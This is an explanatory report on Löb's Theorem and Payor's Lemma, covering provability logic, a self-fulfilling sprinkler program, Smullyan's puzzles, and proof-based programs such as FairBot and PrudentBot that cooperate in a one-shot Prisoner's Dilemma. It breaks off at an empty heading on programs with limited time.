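# Löb's Theorem and Payor's Lemma: When Acting on a Belief Makes It True

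## Background: how a proof system talks about its own proofs

Löb's Theorem and Payor's Lemma are two results in mathematical logic about systems that can prove things about their own proofs. Researchers who study rational agents read them as results about belief and action. A loose everyday example is a shopkeeper who believes the shop will do well and therefore stocks it better, after which it does do well. In the stricter logical version, an agent starts with only a disposition to bring about some outcome if it comes to believe that the outcome will happen. The question is whether this disposition alone can make the belief true, before the agent has any evidence for it.

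A reader commenting on *Comparing Payor & Löb*, by abramdemski (2025), took the two results as two ways that acting on a belief can make it true. Löb's Theorem covers an agent that endorses a belief, meaning that its policy is to bring about the outcome once it believes in it. Payor's Lemma covers a group that would act on a hope its members share. Both results use "belief" in a narrow sense, in which an agent believes x when a particular formal system has a proof of x. They depend on what that system can prove about itself, so neither shows that confidence in general makes things true.

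### Proofs as numbers

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further sentences from them. Under the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, a computer must be able to decide whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step applies a rule correctly. It can therefore decide whether a given list of sentences is a proof.

The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, a theory of the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Seven of its axioms govern zero, the step from one number to the next, addition and multiplication. The rest are cases of induction: if 0 has some property, and the number after any number with the property has it too, then every number has it. PA has one such axiom for each property its language can express. That makes infinitely many, but a computer can check whether any given sentence is one of them. Logicians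 write PA ⊢ x, or just ⊢ x when the system is clear, to mean that PA proves the sentence x.

PA is about numbers and contains no words for sentences or proofs. Kurt Gödel got around this by coding sentences as numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* gives a small example in which the symbol "0" has the number 1 and "=" has the number 5, so the sentence "0 = 0" becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1. These numbers serve as powers of the first three primes, and the code of the sentence is the product 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Because every number splits into primes in only one way, anyone can recover the sequence from the code. For example, 18 is 2¹ × 3², which gives the sequence 1, 2. If 2 stands for the "next number" mark, 18 is the code of the expression for "the number after 0".

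A proof is a sequence of sentences, so it gets a code as well. Because checking a proof is mechanical, "n is the code of a proof of the sentence with code m" is a relation between numbers that PA can express, of the same kind as "n is a multiple of m" but more complicated. PA can therefore also express "there is a number that codes a proof of x", which logicians abbreviate as □x, pronounced "box x".

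⊢ x is a statement about PA, made from outside the system, whereas □x is a sentence of arithmetic inside it. □x is true or false, PA may or may not be able to prove it, and it can form part of a longer sentence such as □x → x ("if x is provable, then x"). ⊢ □x means that PA proves that it proves x. *Payor's Lemma*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, where much of this work has appeared, compares this to knowing that you know what 1 + 1 is.

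### Three rules and an arrow

Almost every argument about □ uses at least one of three rules that Martin Löb isolated in the 1950s. The main modern account of them is the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*.

- Necessitation: if ⊢ x, then ⊢ □x. PA proves that 2 + 2 = 4, so it also proves that a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 exists.
- Distributivity: ⊢ □(x → y) → (□x → □y). Put a proof of "if Ann comes, Bob comes" together with a proof of "Ann comes", and the result is a proof of "Bob comes".
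- The third rule, usually known as axiom 4: ⊢ □x → □□x. If there is a proof that Ann comes, then there is also a proof that such a proof exists, since one can write out the checking of the first proof as a second one.

Necessitation applies only to sentences that the system has already proved. It does not allow the step from "x is true" to "x is provable", and x → □x is not in general a theorem. The third rule, unlike necessitation, is a sentence inside the system, so it applies even under a supposition such as "suppose x had a proof", when no proof has been found. The first two rules together imply that if ⊢ x → y, then ⊢ □x → □y. For example, "both programs cooperate" implies "the first program cooperates", so a proof of the former guarantees a proof of the latter.

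The arrow in these rules, which logicians call material implication, is weaker than the "if … then" of ordinary speech. The sentence x → y is false only when x is true and y is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* calls this "logic's first surprise". *The Logic of Conditionals*, in the same encyclopedia, gives the odd example of two claims, "if John is a doctor, he has red hair" and "if John has red hair, he is a doctor". At least one of them must be true, whoever John is. If he is not a doctor, for example, the first claim is true because its first part is false.

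This causes problems when the sentences describe choices. If an agent will leave a ten-dollar bill on the table, then "if it takes the ten dollars, it gets nothing" and "if it takes the ten dollars, it gets a million" are both true. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) gives a similar warning about games between programs: if an opponent cooperates no matter what, then "if I provably cooperate, my opponent cooperates" is true, although the opponent's choice does not depend on anyone else's.

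The sentence □x → x is also a material implication, so it is true whenever x has no proof. abramdemski calls □x "belief" in x, □x → x "reliability" (if the agent believes x, x is true), and □(□x → x) "trust" (the agent believes that its belief in x would be reliable). In these terms, an agent's belief-forming system can be reliable even if the agent cannot prove that it is.

### What PA cannot prove about PA

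A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. This matters because every sentence follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves everything, and its proofs don't show that anything is true. Let ⊥ stand for a plainly false sentence such as 0 = 1, and let ¬ stand for "not". Then ¬□⊥ ("there is no proof of 0 = 1") expresses, inside PA, that PA is consistent.

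A system is sound if everything it proves is true, which is a stronger property than consistency. Nearly all mathematicians believe that PA is sound for the whole numbers. A theorem Gödel published in 1931 implies that a system can be consistent but unsound.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent formal system containing elementary arithmetic does not prove its own consistency. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove ¬□⊥. Adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA then gives a system that is consistent, because PA could not refute the axiom, but unsound, because it proves something false.

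The theorem limits what PA can prove. People can still have good grounds to think PA is consistent, and a different system can prove it. The simplest such system is PA+1, which is PA with "PA is consistent" as an extra axiom. PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency, but PA+2 can prove that PA+1 is consistent, and so on.

Gödel's theorem also limits what PA can prove about its own reliability. The sentence ¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, since an implication with a false second part is true only when its first part is false. So Gödel's theorem already gives a case in which PA cannot prove □x → x, namely where x is 0 = 1. Löb's Theorem shows that this failure is typical, because PA proves □x → x only for those sentences x that it already proves. Somebody outside PA who takes it to be sound accepts □x → x for every x, but PA itself proves very few of these sentences.

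### Three logics, and a model with two worlds

The three rules also make sense when □ means something other than provability. Modal logic is the general study of such operators, including "it is necessary that" and "the agent believes that". Three modal logics are relevant to this report.

| Logic | What it contains |
|---|---|
| K | Ordinary propositional logic, necessitation and distributivity |
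| K4 | K with □x → □□x added |
| GL | K with □(□x → x) → □x added |

The axiom of GL, named for Gödel and Löb, is Löb's Theorem written as a single sentence. In abramdemski's vocabulary, trust in x yields belief in x. GL proves □x → □□x without taking it as an axiom, so each logic in the table proves everything that the one above it proves. A weaker logic proves less but applies more widely. The proof of Payor's Lemma uses only K, so the lemma holds for any notion of belief that obeys the first two rules, even one unrelated to arithmetic.

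Sentences of GL are built from letters, □ and the usual connectives. Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that GL proves such a sentence if and only if PA proves every sentence of arithmetic that results from replacing the letters with sentences of arithmetic and □ with provability in PA. There is a mechanical test for whether GL proves a given sentence, but none for PA as a whole, so this part of arithmetic is unusually easy to work in.

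The test rests on possible-world models, also known as Kripke models after the logician Saul Kripke. They serve the same purpose in modal logic as the rows of a truth table in ordinary logic. A model consists of some worlds, arrows between some of them, and a list of which basic sentences are true at which world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* gives the one rule added to those of ordinary logic, which is that □x is true at a world if x is true at every world reached by an arrow from it. For games between programs, transhumanist_atom_understander suggests thinking of the worlds as levels of imagination. The first world is reality, the second is one player's picture of the opponent, and the third is that imagined opponent's picture of the first player.

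The formula □A → A can be false in a model with two worlds, w and v, and a single arrow, from w to v. Let A be false at w and true at v. Then □A is true at w, because the only arrow out of w leads to a world where A is true. Since A is false at w, □A → A is false there, which means that A is believed at w but the belief is wrong.

The same drawing gives a small example of Gödel's second theorem. No arrow leaves v, so there is no world that could make a sentence beginning with □ false at v. Every such sentence is therefore true at v, including □⊥. At w, □⊥ is false, because an arrow leads from w to v and ⊥ is false at v. So ¬□⊥, which expresses consistency, is true at w. It would be provable at w only if it were true at v, and it is not, so at w the system is consistent but does not prove its own consistency.

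Which arrows a model may have depends on the logic. K allows any pattern. K4 requires that if arrows lead from one world to a second and from the second to a third, another leads directly from the first to the third. GL adds that no chain of arrows may go on forever, which also rules out loops. For example, K4 allows a model with a single world that has an arrow to itself, but GL does not. If A is false in that world, then □A is false too, so □A → A is true. Since the only arrow leads back to the same world, □(□A → A) is also true. This world therefore has trust in A without belief in A.

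### Programs as sentences

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) connects sentences with agents through the game in its title. Each of two players either cooperates or defects. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the paper's version, the players are programs, and each can read the other's source code before moving.

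A program X can be represented as a formula of arithmetic with one blank. Filling the blank with the Gödel number of an opponent Y, which serves as Y's source code, produces a sentence, X(Y). X cooperates with Y if this sentence is true and defects if it is false. When the two players are fixed, A can stand for "program A cooperates" and B for "program B cooperates". □A then means that there is a proof that A cooperates.

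This works because a program's source code determines what it does, and proofs can start from the code. For example, DefectBot is a program that defects against everyone, and PA proves that it defects. But PA does not prove that PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, so PA would have to prove its own consistency to rule out such a proof. PA+1 can rule it out. So a program that acts on the absence of a proof will often be harder to reason about than one that acts on finding a proof.

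The representation is idealised in one respect, because □x means only that a proof of x exists, however long, whereas a real program has to stop searching at some point. Barasz and colleagues justify this simplification by pointing out that there are versions of Löb's Theorem for proofs of limited length, so the same results hold for programs that do halt if the limit is large enough.

A program that can prove things about its own code is a simple example of an embedded agent, an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the idea by contrasting two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from the outside. He is big enough to hold the whole game in mind and affects it only through the controller, so the game is a function from button presses to pictures. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve.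 She has no clean input or output channels, is smaller than the environment, and is made of the same sort of parts. She can also reason about herself and change herself. Her choice of action is a fact about the environment, and she may be able to prove it before she acts.

This fits poorly with the usual picture of choice, in which an agent compares what would follow from each option. It also lets an embedded agent make a belief reliable by being ready to act on it, which a mathematician studying numbers cannot do. PA cannot in general prove □x → x. But if x is "this program cooperates", and the code tells the program to cooperate when it finds a proof of x, then PA can prove □x → x from the code.

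The condition □x → x can hold even when x is bad. The reader who commented on abramdemski would therefore rather call it "hope for x" than reliability. In the commenter's view, an agent should be willing to enact x on believing it only if x is worth having, and the same willingness towards a bad outcome is "harmful fatalism".

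## One agent that enacts whatever it proves it will do

Suppose a program controls a garden sprinkler. It searches the proofs of PA one by one for a proof that this same program switches the sprinkler on. If it finds one, it switches the sprinkler on. Otherwise the sprinkler stays off. Let x be the sentence "the program switches the sprinkler on", read as a claim about the program's output, which makes it a sentence of arithmetic.

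Two outcomes seem equally possible. If x has a proof, the program finds it and waters the garden, so x is true. If x has no proof, the program searches forever and never waters the garden, so x is false. Neither outcome contradicts the code's guarantee that x ↔ □x ("x is true if and only if x is provable"), which holds when both sides are true and when both are false. Logicians settled the same puzzle in the 1950s, in a setting without programs.

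### Henkin's question

In June 1952 the logician Leon Henkin published a short query in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. Gödel had constructed a sentence that amounts to "I am not provable" in a formal system. Henkin asked whether the system proves a sentence that amounts to "I am provable", or whether that sentence is independent, meaning that the system can neither prove nor refute it.

Assume the system is sound. If it proved Gödel's sentence, the sentence would be false, so the system does not prove it, and the sentence is true. The same reasoning does not settle whether Henkin's sentence is true, because that sentence is true if it is provable and false if it is not.

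Henkin did not ask whether the system might refute the sentence. In *The Henkin Sentence* (2014), a history of the problem, Volker Halbach and Albert Visser suggest that he had probably seen why a consistent system could not. Refuting "I am provable" means proving that the sentence has no proof. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so a system that proves it has no proof of some sentence also proves its own consistency. Gödel's second theorem rules this out for a consistent system.

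Georg Kreisel gave the first reply in 1953, and his answer depended on which formula is used to express provability. He counted a formula as expressing provability if PA could prove it of exactly the numbers that are codes of PA's theorems. Some strange formulas meet this condition. One of them, in a simplified version that Henkin suggested, is "a is provable, or a is q", where q is the code of the sentence under discussion. That sentence is trivially provable because q is q. Another is "a is provable, and a is not q", which makes the corresponding sentence refutable because it implies that q is not q.

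The sprinkler program can illustrate the second formula. Suppose it ignores any proof about its own watering. Then it never waters, even though its list of accepted theorems is complete and correct. The list omits no proof that the program waters, because PA can prove from the code that it doesn't, and so has no proof that it does (if PA is consistent).

In a 1954 review, Henkin objected to these examples because "a is provable or is equal to q" is a different proposition from "a is provable", even if the two are true of the same numbers. He wanted an answer for the standard formula, "there is a number that codes a proof of a". Later theory supports him. Halbach and Visser point out that Kreisel's refutable example breaks distributivity, the rule for combining a proof of x → y with a proof of x. So an agent must accept the right proofs, and PA must also be able to reason about that acceptance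 by the usual rules.

### Löb's answer

Martin Löb, in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (1955), showed that Henkin's sentence is provable. The first version of the paper dealt only with that sentence. A referee suggested the more general result that now carries Löb's name, and Henkin later confirmed to Visser that he had been the referee. The theorem is:

If ⊢ □x → x, then ⊢ x.

The proof uses an auxiliary sentence L for which PA proves L ↔ (□L → x). In words, L amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then x". Arithmetic has no word for "this", so Löb used a device of Gödel's. It starts with an expression that contains a blank: "if expression number __, with its own number in its blank, is provable, then x". Like every expression, this one has a code number, f. Writing f in the blank produces a sentence about expression number f with f in its blank, which is that same sentence. The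 device works for any x.

The rest is short. Each line below is something PA proves.

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | □x → x | The theorem's hypothesis |
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → x) | How L was built |
| 2 | □L → □(□L → x) | Line 1, by necessitation and distributivity |
| 3 | □L → (□□L → □x) | Line 2, by distributivity |
| 4 | □L → □□L | Axiom 4 |
| 5 | □L → □x | Lines 3 and 4, by ordinary logic |
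| 6 | □L → x | Lines 5 and 0, by ordinary logic |
| 7 | L | Lines 6 and 1, by ordinary logic |
| 8 | □L | Line 7, by necessitation |
| 9 | x | Lines 6 and 8, by ordinary logic |

Lines 1 to 5 hold for any x and show that a proof of L could be turned into a proof of x. Only line 6 uses the hypothesis, to get from "x is provable" to x. Line 6 is also exactly the condition that L expresses, so at line 7 PA has proved L. Line 8 then supplies the premise of line 6, and x follows.

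Löb's paper ends with a paradox that shows why the proof needs line 0. Let B be the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A", where A is any sentence. Suppose B is true. Then the conditional holds and its condition is met, so A is true. This establishes "if B is true, so is A", which is B itself. So B is true, and therefore A is true, and the same reasoning would make every sentence true. The argument has the same structure as the table, with "true" in place of "provable". The step at line 6 then needs no extra assumption, because x always follows from "x is true". With provability, □x → x has to be established separately for the x in question, which is why Löb's argument proves only some sentences.

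Henkin's question is a special case. If PA proves h ↔ □h, it proves □h → h, so by Löb's Theorem it proves h.

The sprinkler program switches the sprinkler on if it finds a proof of x, the statement that it will do so. PA can verify this from the program's code, so PA proves □x → x. By Löb's Theorem, PA also proves x. Since a proof exists, the program eventually finds it and waters the garden. It could never have searched forever, although this isn't obvious from the program's description.

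The theorem requires only that the program waters if there is a proof. It still applies if the program also waters without one, for example on Sundays.

The proof depends on the program's code, which is fixed before the search begins and contains only a conditional instruction to water if the search finds a proof. No step depends on the outcome of the search, so the reasoning isn't circular, though it can look as if the proof assumes that the program will water.

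### The same argument as a party invitation

The reasoning can also be put in ordinary language. Something is "implicit" if you know it outright or if it follows logically from things you know. You are hoping for an invitation to a party, and the host sends you a message saying that if it is implicit that you have an invitation, then you have one.

Let S be the sentence "If this sentence is implicit, you have an invitation", which we don't assume is true. Suppose S were implicit. You could then work through the steps that lead to S, so it would also be implicit that S is implicit. Together, S and the fact that S is implicit imply that you have an invitation, so your invitation would be implicit too. By the host's message, you would then have one.

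You have just worked out that if S is implicit, you have an invitation, and this statement is S itself. You worked it out from the host's message and some logic, all of which you know, so S is implicit. Therefore you have an invitation.

The host's message corresponds to line 0. A host can make the message true because hosts decide who has an invitation. If a stranger had sent it, you could go through the same steps and still be turned away.

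The argument is weak as an account of real people. People do not draw every consequence of what they know, and somebody could accept each premise without being convinced of the conclusion. The argument also depends on defining "implicit" as "logically derivable". Most people would not use the word that way, and some of the steps fail on a looser meaning. The example does show that the argument can be made outside arithmetic, in any language in which people can talk about what follows from what and refer to their own sentences.

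### What a system can trust

Mathematicians usually take Löb's Theorem as bad news, because it means that PA can prove □x → x only where it proves x anyway.

Gödel noticed part of this much earlier. In a 1933 paper that treated "provable" as a modal operator, he remarked that the principle □(□p → p) fails for provability in any formal system containing arithmetic. His reason was that when p is a falsehood, □p → p expresses the system's consistency, which the system cannot prove.

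In abramdemski's vocabulary, this negative reading is that trust and belief are the same thing:

□(□x → x) ↔ □x

The direction from belief to trust is trivial. If x is true, then "if x is provable, x is true" is also true, because a material implication is true whenever its second part is. So PA proves x → (□x → x), and by necessitation and distributivity it proves □x → □(□x → x). An agent that believes x therefore needs no further assumption to trust its belief in x.

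The direction from trust to belief is the axiom of GL, the single-sentence form of Löb's Theorem. Halbach and Visser derive it by applying the theorem to the axiom itself. Let P be □(□x → x) → □x. By Löb's Theorem, PA proves P if it proves □P → P. Suppose □P, and suppose also □(□x → x), which is the first part of P. Axiom 4 turns the second supposition into □□(□x → x). Combining that with □P by distributivity gives □□x. Distributivity also turns the second supposition into □□x → □x. Together these give □x, the second part of P.

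The equivalence does not extend to reliability itself. If PA is consistent, it is reliable about 0 = 1 but cannot prove that it is.

Raymond Smullyan's *Forever Undecided* (1987), a book of logic puzzles, names the two attitudes an agent might take to its own beliefs. A "conceited" reasoner believes, of every proposition, that if he believes it, it is true. A "modest" reasoner believes this only of propositions he already believes. In these terms, Löb's Theorem is the claim that any reasoner whose beliefs obey the three rules, and who can form sentences like L, is modest.

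Smullyan describes an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. A native tells a conceited visitor, who believes that his own beliefs are never wrong, "You will never believe that I am a knight." The visitor reasons as follows. Suppose this man is a knave. Then his statement is false, so I will come to believe he is a knight. But my beliefs are never wrong, so he will be a knight, which contradicts the supposition. The visitor concludes that the native is a knight, and this belief makes the native's statement false. The native is therefore a knave, and the visitor is wrong because he trusted his own accuracy. The consequence would be worse for PA. If PA proved □x → x for every x, then by Löb's Theorem it would prove every x, including 0 = 1.

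### What an agent can arrange

The theorem is an odd tool for studying numbers, because usually the only way to prove □x → x is to prove x. But for the sprinkler program, □x → x follows from the code, so we can prove it without first knowing whether the program waters.

abramdemski describes the positive reading of Löb's Theorem as a recipe. The agent chooses a desirable x and makes □x → x (reliability) both true and provable. Because reliability is provable, we have trust, □(□x → x). By Löb's Theorem, trust implies belief, □x, and reliability then gives x. Endorsing a belief in x in this way is enough to bring about both the belief and the outcome.

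The commenter's word "hope" suits this use, because □x → x now expresses a judgement that x is worth enacting, which the agent's will carries out, and not a finding about how accurate the agent's beliefs happen to be. "Reliability" remains the better word in cases such as "0 = 1", where nobody wants anything or does anything. (For groups, the commenter would also replace "trust" with "coordination".)

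If watering is a good idea, the programmer could have written "switch the sprinkler on" and left out the search for proofs, since the program controls x completely. The commenter's justification for the condition is that it should be easier to decide on x if you already believe x. That is rarely true when one agent can bring about x alone, but it often is when x also needs other people to do their part, because believing that x will happen then includes believing that they will do it.

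The commenter also gives a looser version, with "probably x" in place of "provably x". Suppose a high probability for x on a prediction market is enough to make you do x. Your readiness to respond then raises that probability and brings "probably x" closer to being true. The analogy has the right structure, but Löb's Theorem is about proofs and does not carry over directly to probabilities.

### Why this is not wishful thinking

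Another of Smullyan's puzzles shows what distinguishes the positive reading from self-deception. Summarized as the claim that a belief comes true if you resolve to act on it, the reading can sound like permission to deceive yourself.

A man with rheumatism is thinking of trying the sulphur baths on the island of knights and knaves. His doctor tells him that the cure is largely psychological and that if he believes it will work, it will. He trusts the doctor, takes the cure, and then begins to worry, because he has no evidence that the cure works or that he will ever believe it does. A native tells him, "If you ever believe that I am a knight, then the cure will work."

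The native's remark corresponds to L, and the doctor's corresponds to line 0. The man reasons that if he ever believes the native is a knight, he will believe what the native said, and he will also believe that he believes the native is a knight. He will therefore believe that the cure will work, and by the doctor's remark, it will. So if he ever believes the native is a knight, the cure will work. This is exactly what the native said, so the native is a knight. Now that the man believes this, he concludes that the cure will work. If he could form sentences like L himself, he would need only the doctor's remark.

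Smullyan adds that the cure works if the doctor was right. The argument takes the man from accepting □x → x to believing x, whether or not □x → x is true. If the doctor was wrong, the man still comes to believe x by the same reasoning, but his rheumatism remains.

No policy of the sprinkler program can affect whether it rains. Let r be "it rains at noon". A programmer can give the program some axioms about weather and have it search for a proof of r. If the axioms are sound, □r → r is true, but the program can prove it only if it can already prove r. The programmer could add □r → r as a further axiom, phrased so that □ covers proofs that use the new axiom. By Löb's Theorem, the program would then prove that it rains at noon, even on days when it doesn't. This is wishful thinking, and the fault lies in the added axiom. The original program needed no such axiom, because □x → x followed from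 its code, and running the code made it true.

So the first requirement is that x be in the agent's power. The second is that the agent's policy be provable, and this can fail even when the first is met. Suppose the program's goal is for water to reach the plants. If the program finds a proof that water will reach them, it sends a signal that opens a valve. So if there were a proof, the water would flow. But if the program's axioms contain nothing about the valve, the program can't prove this conditional. Löb's Theorem applies only if the conditional is provable, so the program finds no proof and the plants get no water. Adding an accurate description of the valve to the axioms would be enough to make the water flow, with no change to the garden, the valve or the program's policy.

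Third, the search must run long enough. Suppose the sprinkler program reads only proofs of up to a million characters. Its code then guarantees only that the program waters if x has a proof of at most a million characters, which is weaker than □x → x.

Löb's Theorem as originally stated no longer applies, because the rules behind it assume that proofs can be any length. Two proofs that each fit within the limit may exceed it when joined, so distributivity can fail. Writing out the check of a proof generally takes more room than the proof itself, so axiom 4 can fail too. Line 8 now requires L to have a proof that fits within the limit. If the limit is too low, the search finds nothing and the sprinkler stays off, which is the outcome Löb's Theorem ruled out for the unlimited program.

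Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited resources for writing and checking proofs. The proof has to track the length of the proofs involved at each step, which isn't necessary in the original theorem. If the limits are large enough to fit the whole argument, a program that always halts can still find the proof of its own action before it stops.

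## Two programs that each cooperate if they can prove the other will

The sprinkler program completely controlled its outcome, but each player in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma chooses only one of the two moves that determine the outcome. The players meet once, so neither can build a reputation or retaliate later. Critch uses the payoffs below, with the row player's payoff first in each cell.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
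|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who switches from cooperation to defection raises their own payoff by 1 and lowers the opponent's by 2, whatever the opponent does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of moves from which neither player can gain by changing only their own move. Each player gets 1, although both would have gotten 2 if they had cooperated.

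### Submitting a program instead of a move

Now suppose that each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's source code before it moves. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a "program equilibrium" if neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

Two copies of DefectBot, which always defects, are still an equilibrium. But there are others, because a player who changes programs may also change what the opponent does. In the 1980s Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described a program that cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. Two copies of it cooperate, and each player gets 2. If one player submits a different program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1, so neither player has a reason to switch. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning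 it never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

Tennenholtz used programs of this type to prove a much more general result, known as a folk theorem. If the players could reach a set of payoffs by acting independently, and each player gets at least as much as they could secure if all the others tried to minimize their payoff, then some program equilibrium produces those payoffs.

These equilibria are fragile because they depend on the exact text of the source code. If one programmer adds a comment to CliqueBot, or writes it in Python when the other has used C++, the two programs defect against each other even though they follow the same rule. A programmer could include a list of acceptable opponents, but would then have to work out in advance which programs belong on it. A better program could judge unfamiliar opponents by what they do.

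### FairBot against FairBot

FairBot cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. If A stands for "FairBot cooperates" and B for "the opponent cooperates", its rule is A ↔ □B.

It is hard to guess what two FairBots do. Each cooperates only after finding a proof that the other cooperates, and neither has an instruction to go first. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and none of them at first gave both the right answer and a valid reason. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports a similar result from talks to about 100 computer science students and faculty. After five minutes of small-group discussion, around 95% predicted that the proof search would run out and the programs would defect.

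The two programs cooperate. If they are copies, A and B are the same sentence, so the rule becomes A ↔ □A. This is Henkin's sentence, and Löb's Theorem shows that it is provable. Barasz and colleagues credit the cooperation result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev.

The case of two copies doesn't yet show any advantage over CliqueBot. So suppose two people wrote FairBot independently and their code looks nothing alike. A and B are now different sentences, so the proof needs a few more lines. The symbol ∧ means "and".

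| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □B → A, and □A → B | The code of the two programs |
| 2 | (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B) | Line 1, by ordinary logic |
| 3 | □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B) | A proof of both sentences yields a proof of each |
| 4 | □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B) | Lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | A ∧ B | Line 4, by Löb's Theorem |

Line 4 is the reliability condition □x → x, with "both programs cooperate" as x. The sprinkler program met this condition by itself, but here each program's code supplies only half of it, because neither program controls what the other does. Since PA proves A ∧ B, it proves B, so the first FairBot finds the proof it is searching for. The second finds a proof of A in the same way.

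The two FairBots need not use the same axioms. According to Barasz and colleagues, their formal systems only need to share a core for which Löb's Theorem holds and which can prove that both systems contain it. For example, one FairBot could search for proofs in PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, and the other in PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent. They still cooperate, because both systems contain PA and the proof above needs nothing more.

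### Why nobody can exploit FairBot

FairBot cooperates only if it has a proof that its opponent cooperates. If its proof system is sound, the opponent cooperates whenever FairBot does, so no opponent can get 3 against it. An opponent that FairBot can prove will cooperate gets 2. Two FairBots are therefore a program equilibrium.

A FairBot can be exploited if its axioms are unsound. Suppose a FairBot searches for proofs in PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", and its opponent cooperates if and only if PA proves 0 = 1. PA does not prove this, so the opponent defects. But from the false axiom, FairBot can prove that PA proves 0 = 1, and hence that the opponent cooperates. FairBot then cooperates and gets 0. The same FairBot achieves mutual cooperation with other FairBots, so two programs can cooperate even when one uses axioms that would let a third program exploit it.

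A sound FairBot defects against DefectBot, since there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, but PA can't prove that FairBot defects. PA proves that B is false, so FairBot's rule A ↔ □B becomes A ↔ □⊥. This makes "FairBot cooperates with DefectBot" equivalent to "PA is inconsistent". A PA proof that FairBot defects would therefore prove PA's consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

PA+1 has the missing axiom, so it can prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. The system an observer uses doesn't affect the game between FairBot and DefectBot, but it matters when a third program tries to determine how FairBot would treat DefectBot.

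### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and gets 2. FairBot could have gotten 3 at no risk by defecting.

Barasz and colleagues think FairBot is wrong to cooperate with CooperateBot, though some readers may approve. They defend their view with a joke about a cold. You are ill and deciding whether to go out. The virus could "choose" to mutate and put you in hospital, but you know it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus is a CooperateBot, yet nobody thinks you should cooperate with it by going out and infecting your friends. Cooperating achieves nothing if the opponent's behaviour doesn't depend on any prediction of what you will do.

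Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates if it finds two proofs:

- a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot;
- a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

Requiring the proof in PA makes PrudentBot unexploitable, for the same reason as FairBot. Requiring the proof in PA+1 excludes opponents that cooperate with everyone. CooperateBot cooperates even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot finds no proof that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore defects against CooperateBot and gets 3.

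PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot. Let P be "PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot" and F be "FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot". As shown above, PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. Checking a proof is mechanical, so PA can verify that PA+1 has this proof. PA therefore proves that FairBot meets the requirement about DefectBot, and PrudentBot's rule reduces to P ↔ □F. FairBot's rule is F ↔ □P. These are the same two rules as in the table, so Löb's Theorem again gives mutual cooperation. PA+1 also proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, so two PrudentBots cooperate by the same argument.

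Now suppose that PrudentBot looks for both proofs in PA. PA can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, so this version of PrudentBot defects against FairBot. PA also can't prove that the new PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, so two copies of it defect against each other. Both programs still defect against DefectBot, but PrudentBot's search can no longer find a proof that they do.

PrudentBot needs a test of this kind. Suppose a program's rule depends only on what PA can prove about how the opponent treats it. If the program provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates in return, and CooperateBot provably cooperates too. PA proves the same thing about both opponents, so the program must treat them alike. To tell them apart, its rule must also depend on how they would treat another program.

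### More strength is not always enough

Barasz and colleagues note that PrudentBot could search for its proof about DefectBot in PA+2 or a stronger system, and would then cooperate with more opponents without becoming exploitable. But no fixed system is strong enough for every opponent.

The simplest program in the WaitFairBot family cooperates if PA is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates with it. If PA is consistent, the consistency condition doesn't change how WaitFairBot responds to a given proof, but it does change what others can prove about WaitFairBot. "WaitFairBot cooperates" now implies that PA is consistent, so PA can't prove it. FairBot therefore finds no proof that WaitFairBot cooperates, and defects. WaitFairBot likewise finds no proof that FairBot cooperates, and defects. Without the consistency condition, both programs would cooperate.

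Later members of the family use stronger systems and require those systems to be consistent. Barasz and colleagues study a class of programs, including FairBot and PrudentBot, whose behaviour depends only on what is provable about the opponent's moves. They report that any program in this class that defects against DefectBot will fail to cooperate with any sufficiently late member of the family. This is one reason they doubt that any program in the class is the best in a useful sense. A more basic reason is that anyone can write an opponent that punishes one particular program and rewards all the others.

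### Programs with limited time

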